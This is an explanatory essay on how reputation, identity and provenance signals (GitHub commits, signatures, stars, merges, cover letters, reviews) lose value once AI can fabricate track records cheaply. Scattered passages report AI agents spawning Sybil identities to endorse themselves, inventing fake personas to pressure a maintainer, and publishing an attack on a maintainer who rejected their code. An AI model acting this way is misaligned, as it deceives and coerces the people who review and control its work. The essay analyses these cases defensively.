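# Reputation and provenance when AI can fabricate track records

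## What reputation, identity and provenance are each meant to show

A reputation system gathers information about how people, companies or programs have behaved and shows it to strangers who must decide whether to deal with them. Seller ratings on eBay, the auction site, are the classic case. Contribution histories on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, serve a similar purpose less formally. A maintainer (someone who can accept changes to a project) can see how old an account is, which changes it has proposed and which of them other maintainers accepted. That visible history is the account's track record. Any fact in it that observers use to predict behaviour is a reputation signal.

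Many of these signals used to be tedious to fake because somebody had to write the code, the reviews and the friendly emails. AI models can now write all of them for little money. Some signals are no easier to fake than before, because a model can write a hundred plausible patches in an afternoon but cannot speed up the ageing of a new account. The important property of each signal is its forging difficulty, meaning the money, elapsed time and cooperation from others that a dishonest party needs to show it. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person or organisation (their principal), also present track records of their own and rely on those of others.

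### The two jobs of a reputation system

A reputation system helps strangers learn who is reliable. It also gives the parties it tracks a reason to behave well, because future partners will see their record. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) links these functions to two things a buyer may not know. A company that hires a consultant may not know how skilled the consultant is (hidden information) and may be unable to observe how hard the consultant works (hidden action). Past results help with the first problem because skill persists. They help with the second because a consultant who slacks will lose future clients, provided those clients hear about it.

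In *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, Tadelis imagines a buyer who pays $15 in advance for an item worth $25 to her. Shipping costs the seller $5. An honest seller ships the item and makes $10, while an opportunist keeps the $15 and sends nothing. The buyer therefore gains $10 if the seller is honest and loses $15 otherwise. If p is the probability that the seller is honest, a single purchase is worth the risk only when 10p ≥ 15(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.6.

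Now suppose the same seller offers a second item a month later, and a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, with δ between 0 and 1. An opportunist who cheats at once makes $15 and never sells to this buyer again. One who ships the first item and cheats on the second makes 10 + 15δ, which is more if δ is above 1/3. The prospect of a second sale also makes warier buyers willing to take the first risk. A patient buyer will do so with p as low as 3/7, about 43%, even if she expects every opportunist to cheat immediately, because she can buy again if the first sale is honest.

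So the incentive works for a month. But the honest seller and the opportunist now have the same spotless record, so the buyer cannot use it to tell them apart. A clean history may belong to a reliable party or to one that has not yet had enough reason to cheat.

Records change behaviour. *Giving Gossips Their Due*, a paper on the economics of shared information, summarises an experiment published by Bolton and colleagues in 2004, in which accurate information about sellers made buyers more trusting and sellers more trustworthy than in a market without it. Repeated dealings between the same two partners had a larger effect.

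A good record is always a record of something in particular, and Bar-Isaac and Tadelis advise researchers to ask "reputation for what". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which deals with AI agents that hand work to one another, distinguishes reputation from trust for this reason. It treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold that a delegator sets for a given task. An agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, so a delegator assigning a dangerous job should not rely on a long record of easy ones.

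### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People often say that they want to "verify" an account or a piece of software. They may have any of four questions in mind:

- Identity: is this the same party as before?
- Personhood: does a distinct human stand behind this account?
- Provenance: where did this thing come from, who or what made it, and by which steps?
- Reputation: has this party behaved well?

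The usual tool for the identity question is a cryptographic key. Whoever holds the private half of a key pair can repeatedly prove that they are the party that used it before. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), observed that most earlier research on electronic identity had focused on this persistence and on making identities hard to forge, and had given little attention to whether two identities belong to different parties. A key can't show that, because anyone can generate a thousand keys, each persistent and unforgeable.

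Provenance concerns things, unlike identity and personhood, which concern parties. When GitHub added provenance statements to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, its *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compared them to an art historian's chronology of who has owned a painting. Each statement links a published package to the exact version of the source code it was built from and to the steps used to build it.

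The case of XZ Utils shows how little answering one of these questions settles the others. XZ Utils is a data-compression library that much of the Linux world relies on, and its founder, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In October 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending fixes. According to The Intercept (2024), Tan gained the developers' trust and became a co-maintainer, able to add code without anyone else's approval. A backdoor, which is a hidden way for an attacker to get in, was then added to the software. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates the public disclosure to March 29, 2024, about twenty-nine months after Tan arrived.

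The account behind the malicious code was the same one that had been sending useful fixes since 2021, so an identity check would have passed. A provenance check would also have passed, at least if it tested whether the code came from someone entitled to release it, because a co-maintainer had put it there. Tan's reputation was good because the earlier work had been good. Tan's record resembles that of Tadelis's opportunist, except that the good behavior lasted more than two years instead of one month.

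It is unclear whether proof of personhood would have helped. CyberScoop, a security news site, describes two further personas, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", who pressed Collin in 2022 over his slow updates, apparently to get Tan on board as a maintainer. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, calls the exchanges fictitious human interactions. Proof that Tan, Kumar and Ens were three different people would have ruled out one person running all three personas, but not three people working together, and it would have shown nothing about the code.

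Even the most rigorous provenance has the same gap. According to npm's documentation, a provenance statement does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code, and the security blog AutoDoc Security Notes describes malicious packages that were published through the legitimate release pipeline of TanStack, a JavaScript project. A lack of evidence about reputation, identity or provenance does not prove guilt either. A developer may have done ten years of excellent work under a pseudonym without ever showing anyone a passport. Someone whose passport has just been verified may also have no work to show.

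AI agents make two of these questions even harder to answer. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping as a threat, in which an agent runs on an altered or malicious model while its registered identity stays the same. The agent is then nominally the same party, but its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. Personhood does not carry over to agents at all. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that the methods for establishing it in humans rely on the body or on social ties. An agent has no body, and its operator can copy its capabilities at almost no cost.

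### What makes a signal informative

An observer learns nothing from evidence that a dishonest party can produce as easily as an honest one. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers, who cannot observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his model, a signal distinguishes good applicants from bad ones only if the bad ones need more money, time or effort to acquire it.

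In his example, low-productivity workers are worth 1 to an employer and high-productivity workers are worth 2. Education adds nothing to productivity. Acquiring y units of it costs a low-productivity worker y and a high-productivity worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. A low-productivity worker gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, so y* must exceed 1. A high-productivity worker gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly.

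Suppose a new tool lets the low-productivity group also get its education for y/2. Both groups then make the same choice, so everyone gets the education if the requirement is below 2 and nobody does if it is above 2. No requirement separates the groups, so raising it does not restore the signal. A maintainer who responds to a flood of machine-written contributions by requiring fifty accepted changes instead of ten has the same problem, unless the extra forty are harder for the attacker than for the honest newcomer.

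A difference in cost is necessary, but Spence showed that it is not enough. If education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would cost too little to deter low-productivity workers, and three would cost high-productivity workers more than they gained in wages, so education could not distinguish the two groups. Signals also burden honest parties even when they work. With equal numbers in the two groups, an employer without any signal would pay everyone the average, 1.5. Once education sorts the applicants, low-productivity workers get 1 and high-productivity workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education, so both groups are worse off.

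Spence used "signal" for characteristics that a person can alter and "index" for those that are fixed. He classed service records as indices because nobody can change the past. Much of the appeal of online track records is that they seem fixed too, but a party that can fabricate a history or buy someone else's account can alter its record. The record is then a signal, and it is informative only if it is harder or more expensive for untrustworthy parties to obtain than for trustworthy ones.

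### The likelihood ratio

Real signals seldom sort people perfectly, so it helps to have a measure of how much a signal is worth. The likelihood ratio is the share of honest parties who show the signal divided by the share of dishonest parties who show it. An observer starts with prior odds, the odds of honesty before looking at the signal, and multiplies:

odds after seeing the signal = prior odds × likelihood ratio

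At a ratio of 1 the odds do not move and the signal carries no information.

Suppose a hypothetical project has 1,000 would-be contributors, 800 honest and 200 attackers, so the prior odds that a contributor is honest are 4 to 1. Among the honest contributors, 60% have a two-year history of public work. The table compares what happens when 3% of attackers can show such a history with what happens when 40% can.

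| | 3% of attackers can show it | 40% of attackers can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest contributors with the history | 480 | 480 |
| Attackers with the history | 6 | 80 |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 1.5 |
| Odds of honesty, given the history | 80 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Odds of honesty, given no history | about 1.6 to 1 | about 2.7 to 1 |

In the first world, a maintainer who admits everyone with the history lets in one attacker among every 81 people. In the second, it is one in seven. The honest contributors are the same in both worlds, so the increase comes entirely from the attackers, more of whom show the history when it is easier to fake.

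The bottom row, which counts people without a history, shows the opposite pattern. When a history is hard to fake, lacking one is suspicious, and that suspicion falls on 320 honest people as well as 194 attackers. When a history is easy to fake, lacking one means less, so honest newcomers fare worse when the signal is strong.

The prior odds can shift as well. If the attackers in this example ran ten times as many accounts, there would be 2,000 hostile accounts against 800 honest contributors. If 40% of the hostile accounts showed the history, the odds that an account with that history is honest would be 0.6 to 1, so most such accounts would be hostile. A sound estimate of the ratio does not help much if the observer doesn't know how many accounts belong to the same party.

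### The Sybil attack

Security researchers use the term "Sybil attack" for one party running many identities to gain influence meant for many separate parties. Each of those identities is called a Sybil identity. Douceur credits the name to Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research. It refers to *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an AI agent trying to raise its reputation score might discover by chance that it can register many other agent identities and use them to endorse itself. The reputation system treats the number of endorsing identities as a sign of trust, and its operators cannot see that all the endorsements come from one agent.

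Douceur asked whether a network could prevent this without a central authority that certifies each participant's identity. The assumptions in his mathematical model favor the defenders. Messages between honest participants always arrive, cryptography works, and nobody has unlimited computing power. The participants know each other only through messages. A participant who meets a newcomer can either test the newcomer directly or rely on the word of participants it has already accepted.

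A direct test has to demand something that two parties can do and one cannot. Douceur's example is a computational puzzle. The tester sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find values x and z such that a scrambling function (a secure hash), applied to x, y and z strung together, gives a result that ends in n zero bits. The work doubles with every additional zero, while the tester can check the answer in one step. If every identity must solve its own puzzle at the same moment, a party with one computer's worth of power can keep up only one identity. Douceur proved two limits on this:

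- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can present ρ identities. Harder puzzles do not help, since they shut out the weakest honest participant first.
- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, a single party can present any number of identities, because it can solve one puzzle, free its machine and solve the next.

Vouching has a similar weakness. If a participant accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then a group of at least q attackers, or a smaller group with enough computing power to pass as q participants, can vouch for as many false identities as it likes. If the honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, even one attacker with the weakest machine allowed can present a different identity to each group of q testers. With 10,000 honest participants and q set at ten, that attacker can get 1,000 identities accepted.

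To be safe without an authority, then, a network would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of every identity by every participant, and a rule that each new identity needs more vouchers than there are bad participants in the whole system. Douceur concluded that no large network can assume or create these conditions, so a Sybil attack is always possible in practice. The limits are theorems, but the conclusion about practice is a judgement. It is a safe one for the open internet, where a cheap phone and a data centre use the same services, but it has less force for a dozen colleagues who know each other. Extra identities also take resources. A party with ρ times the minimum resources gets ρ identities and has to commit resources to all of them, which may be more than the attack is worth.

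A system can rely on such an authority implicitly. Douceur's example is CFS, a storage system that identified each machine partly by its internet address and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. A proposed privacy feature for the next version of the internet protocol would have weakened this protection against false identities, even if CFS itself stayed the same. An authority also needs a way to tell whether an applicant already holds a certificate under another name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur supplied none, though about half of the papers it covers either proposed certification as the solution or stated the problem without offering a solution.

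## How track records are fabricated and what each signal costs to fake

A developer's GitHub profile mixes evidence the account's owner supplied, evidence GitHub recorded, and evidence that could appear only after somebody else agreed. All three look much the same on the page. How hard a signal is to forge depends mostly on who wrote it and what GitHub checked before displaying it.

### Names and dates on commits

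Most developers record their work with git, a program that keeps a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit holds a set of changes, a short message, and a name, email address and date for both the author, who wrote the change, and the committer, who added it to the history. A pusher then uploads the commit to GitHub. One person often fills all three roles.

Only the person who pushes (uploads) a commit has to log in. Git takes the author's and committer's names from settings on the user's own computer, which Git's documentation distinguishes from login credentials. *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) points out that the pusher can freely alter these fields before uploading. Checkmarx, a security company, showed in 2022 that a commit on GitHub can also be dated earlier than the creation of the account that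 made it, or even of the repository (the project's folder of code and history) that contains it, as SecurityWeek reported. The name and date on a commit are therefore claims by whoever made it, and both are free to fake.

GitHub credits a commit to a profile, and links the two, when the email address in the commit matches one on the account (GitHub, *Troubleshooting missing contributions*). This matching doesn't verify who made the commit, and the person named may never find out (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*). In 2021 attackers put the names of real developers on malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language.

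GitHub doesn't credit every commit to the pusher because, it argues, people often upload each other's work. Holtgrave and colleagues collected 437,211 recent commits from 7,546 repositories and found that the same account was author, committer and pusher for only 30.1% of the commits. A mismatch is weak evidence of forgery, since automated accounts, copies of projects hosted elsewhere and ordinary code review can all produce one. GitHub treats impersonation as abuse and investigates when someone complains.

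*Let's talk about AI slop* (Iskhakov, 2026) describes an honest use of the same gap by Iskhakov's company, Archestra, which was trying to keep automated spam out of its project. GitHub lets a project limit comments and pull requests to "prior contributors", meaning accounts listed as the author of a commit in the project's main history. Archestra wanted to admit newcomers who had completed its onboarding, so it made commits in their names. GitHub now treats those newcomers as prior contributors, although they may not have written any code for the project.

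Investigators of the XZ Utils backdoor had to work with this kind of evidence. A February 2024 commit that quietly disabled a security feature listed Lasse Collin as committer. In his *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Russ Cox says Jia Tan may have forged Collin's name, but he thinks it more likely that Collin overlooked the flaw, since Tan had not bothered to forge the committer on many other changes. In a post hosted by the security project Openwall (2024), an analyst noticed that most of Tan's commits carried a time zone eight hours ahead of UTC, while two recent and much larger ones were three hours ahead, and suspected that serious work on the attack had begun around then. That may be right, but the time zone also comes from the committer's computer, so a careful attacker could have chosen it.

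### Signed commits

A digital signature closes part of this gap. The developer creates a pair of keys, registers the public one with GitHub and signs commits with the private one. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* explains that a commit gets a "Verified" badge if its signature matches a registered key. The badge shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact content. It is not evidence that the signer wrote the code, is a competent programmer or means well.

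Signing keys are free, so an attacker who signs commits under an invented name gets the same "Verified" badge on GitHub as everyone else. Signing hinders an attacker only when they want to impersonate a particular person who signs, because that takes the person's key or access to their account. When people edit files on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, so the badge shows only that someone was using the account. GitHub also keeps the result of its original check, so a commit stays "Verified" after the owner revokes the key.

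Few developers sign their commits. Holtgrave and colleagues examined 25.9 million commits in 50,328 widely used projects and found that 95.4% of committers had never signed one. Sharma and Kancherla looked at 60 leading repositories and found that about 10% of commits were verified, with rates ranging from 2.55% in machine learning to 28.35% in security.

A missing signature is therefore almost uninformative. Even if no attacker ever signed and all the committers in the larger study were honest, 95.4% of honest committers and 100% of attackers would have no signature, a likelihood ratio of 0.954. An observer who started with odds of 4 to 1 that a contributor is honest would lower them to about 3.8 to 1.

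By default, GitHub puts no mark on an unsigned commit. GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits* describes an optional "vigilant mode", which labels unsigned commits in a user's name "Unverified". This helps users who always sign their commits and whose readers check the badges. Projects can also sign finished releases, but those signatures concern where the software came from more than who its developers are.

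### Contribution graphs

GitHub's contribution graph is a grid of small squares, one for each day, that get darker with more activity. According to GitHub's *Profile contributions reference* for the edition that companies host themselves, creating a repository always counts, and so does forking one, which means making a personal copy of somebody else's project. Commits count if they meet certain conditions, and the graph places them by author date. The committer can set that date at will, so the graph is not an independent measurement, though it may look like one because GitHub draws it.

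A contribution graph showing years of steady work can be faked in an afternoon without anyone's approval, and this was true before AI could write code. Back then, a visitor who opened the repositories might have found them empty or full of nonsense. AI has made it easy to fill them with working code and tidy documentation, so a closer look no longer exposes the fake.

Some GitHub accounts have gained credit from projects they had no part in. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, warned about accounts that were approving pull requests that maintainers had closed or merged more than a year earlier. *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs* (Gooding, 2024) explains that the accounts' activity feeds then showed them approving changes to well-known projects. The approvals did not change the software, and the foundation had not seen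 the practice lead directly to an attack.

### Account age

GitHub records when an account was opened, and its owner cannot change that date. Anyone who wants a five-year-old account has to wait five years or buy or steal someone else's. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) describes how an attacker put malicious commits under a bot's name into the projects of Florescu's sixteen-year-old account.

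A thousand accounts take no longer to become five years old than one does. Account age therefore offers little protection against a Sybil attacker who is willing to wait. It is more useful against an attacker who has only just decided to attack and has not bought or stolen an old account.

An old account may also have been inactive for most of its existence. The maintainer Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a contributor with almost no activity on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before. The contributor then sent his project three pull requests, prepared by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that corrected spelling and grammar in comments. The corrections were right, but Neil closed all three because he concluded that they "weren't about our project at all".

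### Stars

A star is GitHub's version of a "like". GitHub records which account gave it and when, but not why. Developers often look at a project's stars when deciding whether to use its code, although star counts correlate only moderately with actual use.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers who charged $0.10 to $2.00 per GitHub star in July 2024, so a thousand stars cost as little as $100. Some sellers promised delivery within hours.

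To measure the trade, He and colleagues built a detector, StarScout, and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. The records contain 326 million stars. StarScout looks for two patterns:

- An account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and is never active again.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least ten repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within some 30-day period.

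The first pattern accounted for 1.06 million suspected fake stars and the second for 4.93 million, about six million in total across 26,254 repositories. Many of these repositories may be innocent, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's stars. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake star campaign.

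Nobody can check directly whether each star is fake. In a malware campaign that others had already exposed, StarScout detected 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had flagged were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were doing something improper, but weaker evidence about any single one. The researchers note that even if StarScout were right 99% of the time, it would have wrongly flagged about 180 repositories. The threshold of 50 also leaves small purchases uncounted.

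Most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably traps for people who downloaded them. Projects that bought stars to become popular got little for their money. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the increase associated with 1% more real stars, and the association turned negative after two months. These are correlations, and projects that buy stars may be struggling for other reasons.

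The accounts in fake campaigns rarely opened issues or pull requests or wrote comments, which He and colleagues regarded as considerably harder to fake than stars. This observation may already be out of date, because their data end in 2024 and coding agents now do all of these things. About 15% of the accounts already had a more natural mix of activity, and the researchers could not tell from some of those profiles whether a real developer was behind the account.

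### Merged pull requests

A merged pull request is harder to get because someone has to accept it. GitHub records which logged-in account merged the change and when. This record is useful evidence only if the person merging is independent of the person proposing, since anyone can open a repository and use a second account to merge their own changes.

An outsider who wanted a pull request merged used to have to find a problem, understand unfamiliar code and write a fix. Neil describes how someone who has never used the software can now have Claude pick the projects, find the problems and submit the fixes. Archestra got 27 pull requests for a single request to support another AI provider, and most of the contributors had not tried to test theirs. One employee spent half a day each week cleaning up. The company built a bot that scored contributors partly on their merged pull requests. Iskhakov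 says the bot did not stop the spam but helped the team tell contributors apart.

Maintainers still reject agents' pull requests more often than people's. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies with this result, including one in which pull requests made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were accepted less often than human ones by the same authors in the same projects. But a low acceptance rate is a weak deterrent when attempts take little effort. An agent that succeeds three times in ten needs a hundred attempts to collect thirty merges, and anyone who counts only merges will miss the seventy failures.

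A merge also doesn't show how carefully the maintainer reviewed the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) began with 11,048 closed pull requests by AI agents and kept 9,799 that humans had reviewed. Only 15.4% of the merged requests had needed a reviewer to give feedback or change the code, and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Some maintainers surely read the code carefully without commenting, so actual scrutiny could be higher than these figures suggest. Rejections are also hard to interpret, because only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent, while the rest came from the project's workflow or had no visible reason.

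Whether a coding agent's change gets merged depends a lot on the project that receives it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes meant to make software faster. Repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while repositories that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Some fixes by Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, were accepted or rejected without any human comment. The accepted and rejected ones were similar in description and size, but the accepted ones were mostly in repositories that merged more agent work overall. Someone who only wants merges can therefore look for lenient projects, so an observer should check where the merges happened before counting them.

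Repositories also accepted more fixes from agents whose work they had merged before. Those that had never seen a particular agent accepted 37% of its fixes, while those that had merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. Maintainers may have learned to trust the agent, or they may have liked agents from the start and accepted more of their work throughout. If they learned to trust the agent, they trust a product that thousands of people use, so a stranger using Copilot may benefit from a record that other people built.

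### Jia Tan and Kai Gritun

Jia Tan built a track record slowly. According to Cox's timeline, Tan was adding changes directly to the project by December 30, 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, and published a first release in March 2023. Tan added the backdoor on February 23, 2024. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan across several projects.

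Much of this work was good. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), most of Tan's legitimate-seeming contributions are still in the source code. Collin's decision to promote Tan was also real, but he made it under pressure from people who probably did not exist. In June 2022 "Jigar Kumar" asked Tan on the public mailing list, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" A week later Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data.

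Kai Gritun is an AI agent whose GitHub account opened on February 1, 2026. Within two weeks it had made 103 pull requests across 95 repositories. Its changes were not malicious, and maintainers merged some of them into major projects. The agent then cited those merges as credentials.

Tan's code and merges were real, but the person, the supporters and the apparent purpose were false. Gritun's code and merges were also real, and the agent was entitled to mention them. If a client wants an agent that can write small fixes that maintainers accept, Gritun's record is direct evidence that it can, especially if the client also looks at the proposals that failed.

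Merges in several major projects once suggested that a person had put in months of work, cared about at least some of those projects, and would lose something by misbehaving, and people are used to drawing those inferences. The seller in Tadelis's example makes $10 by shipping an item and $15 by keeping the money. If an equally good record under a new name costs R dollars and takes no time to build, cheating and starting again yields 15 − R dollars, which is more than 10 whenever R is below 5. So a record that is cheap to replace gives its owner little reason to protect it, even if every entry is true.

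A record that took a lot of work to build doesn't guarantee that the contributor is trustworthy either, as Tan's shows, but that work did limit how many projects one operator could try to gain control of at once. An operator with AI can maintain many such personas through the same waiting period, because writing the patches and friendly emails no longer takes up anyone's working day. No case so far shows whether maintainers would also hand over control sooner.

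The maintainer's decision then becomes the main obstacle, so attackers have reason to pressure the maintainer. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an agent under test had created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving its code, and that the maintainer refused. Pressure can also come after a refusal. When Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed an AI agent's pull request, the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026).

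### Forging costs before and after capable AI

The table shows what a dishonest party needed to fake each signal before AI could program competently, and what it needs now. The star prices are from July 2024. The labour entries are estimates from the cases above, since nobody has directly measured most of the labour involved.

| Signal | Who writes it, and what GitHub checks | Cost before capable AI | Cost now |
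|---|---|---|---|
| Author name and date on a commit | The committer or pusher; GitHub matches the email address to an account | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Signed commit | The key holder; GitHub checks the signature against a registered key | A few minutes under an invented name; a real person's key or account to impersonate someone who signs | The same |
| Contribution graph | GitHub, partly from dates that the committer supplies | Almost nothing for the squares; days of work for convincing projects behind them | Almost nothing for the squares; a little computing for the projects |
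| Account age | GitHub, from its own records | Years of waiting, or the price or theft of an old account | The same, but AI can cheaply keep the account active meanwhile |
| Stars | Other accounts; GitHub records which account and when | $0.10 to $2.00 each | No newer price known; realistic activity for the starring accounts is cheaper |
| Merged pull request in an independent project | The contributor and a maintainer; GitHub records who merged it | Hours or days of skilled work, and a maintainer's decision | A little computing, and a maintainer's decision |
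| Maintainer rights | An existing maintainer, who grants access | For XZ Utils, fourteen months of useful work and a decision under pressure | Much less labour; the maintainer's decision remains, and the wait may or may not be shorter |

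## What cheap signals did to hiring, reviews and academic publishing

Nobody recorded how long developers used to spend on their pull requests, so it is hard to say how much less informative those requests have become. Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for one-off jobs, did record how long applicants spent on their applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025) used these records in *Making Talk Cheap* to study what happened when writing an application stopped taking effort.

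### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Employers on Freelancer.com post jobs, and interested workers reply with a bid and a short letter. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, which drew 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the data at November 30, 2022, the day ChatGPT came out. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced an AI tool that writes the letter from the job description and the worker's profile with one click. Employers can't see who used it.

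Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this time averaged about a minute and a half, with a median of 42 seconds.

An AI model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored each letter on nine questions worth 0, 1 or 2 points each. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task. The other four covered qualities a worker could reuse in every letter, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a letter that nearly copied another by the same worker got no points for it. Scores ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

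Before ChatGPT, a tailored cover letter was a useful signal. A worker's letters scored higher when they took longer to write, and hired workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, on an average bid of $149.

Letters written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the earlier average of 5.2. Of these letters, those that took longer scored lower. The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data, after employers had had time to adjust.

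| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, all applications | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in bid worth as much as a reputation score one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Higher chance of a five-star result per extra point of letter score | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

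All these figures come from real applications and hiring decisions. The dollar values are statistical estimates based on which applicants employers chose from those they had probably looked at.

The letters' scores varied more than before, probably because only some applicants used AI. Employers could still tell a good letter from a bad one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

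The time a worker spent on an application was still informative. Workers who spent twice as long were about three percentage points more likely to get a five-star result, both before and after ChatGPT. Employers can't see this time. Freelancer.com could show it to them, but applicants could then fake it by leaving the page open before clicking "submit".

Employers gave more weight to track records instead. The site's own reputation score, shown in the table, is based mostly on a worker's history there, and it still predicted five-star results. This shift is bad for workers who had never been hired on the site, whose share of applications rose from 13% before ChatGPT to 21% afterwards.

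### What happens to the best and worst workers

The hiring records can't show directly whether employers ended up with less able workers, since nobody tested the applicants. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market. Each worker knows her own ability and her cost of doing the job, and chooses how much to bid and how much effort to put into her letter. More able workers find this effort easier, so they put in more and usually write better letters. Employers see each worker's bid, letter and profile, and hire whoever offers the best value, or nobody.

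They fitted this model to the data from before ChatGPT and then simulated the same market without letters. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Without letters, workers competed mainly on price. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper, less able ones. Employers were hardly affected overall, because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

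These results are simulated, and the real effect may well be smaller. Letters had lost much of their value by 2024, but not all of it. The model also estimates ability from workers' bids and the effort they put into letters, so it could miss abilities that show up only in their past jobs.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), another study of Freelancer.com, also found that letters became less informative, but found no evidence that this changed wages or the overall rate at which workers and employers matched. The match-rate result fits the simulation, in which the hiring rate fell by only 1.5% because employers mostly hired different people rather than fewer. But the simulation also showed a 5% fall in wages, which should have been easier to detect, so the lack of evidence for it counts somewhat against the model.

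In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright let candidates use AI to write their pitches. Evaluators' errors in judging the candidates' expertise rose by 4% to 9%, and the evaluators wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because it improved standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

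### Can anyone spot an AI-written review?

Readers could ignore machine-written text if they could recognise it. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people can recognise AI-generated product reviews. In their first study, an online experiment, participants correctly judged whether reviews were real or AI-generated 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. In the second study, AI models did equally badly or worse at the same task.

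The third study looked at how people and models judged whether reviews were real. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and especially bad at judging fake negative ones, which someone could exploit to damage a competitor. The models tended to classify reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

If a reader correctly identifies 50.8% of real reviews and 50.8% of fake ones, her judgment that a review is real has a likelihood ratio of 0.508/0.492, or about 1.03. If the odds that the review was real were 9 to 1 before she read it, her judgment raises them to 9.3 to 1.

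Specialised software may do better. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained for the task detected fake reviews well, though others have found that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not reliably identify fake reviews, because a satisfied customer may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest review and a seller can pay a person to write a false one.

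Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need to verify that reviewers bought the product. A seller can still get around this by buying its own goods, but every fake review then requires a transaction, plus any fees and shipping.

### When the paper is good but the author can't explain it

A fake review is worthless to the reader, but an AI-written mathematics paper may be correct and important even if it reveals very little about the people whose names are on it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, faces this problem. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Authors used to need that understanding to get the result.

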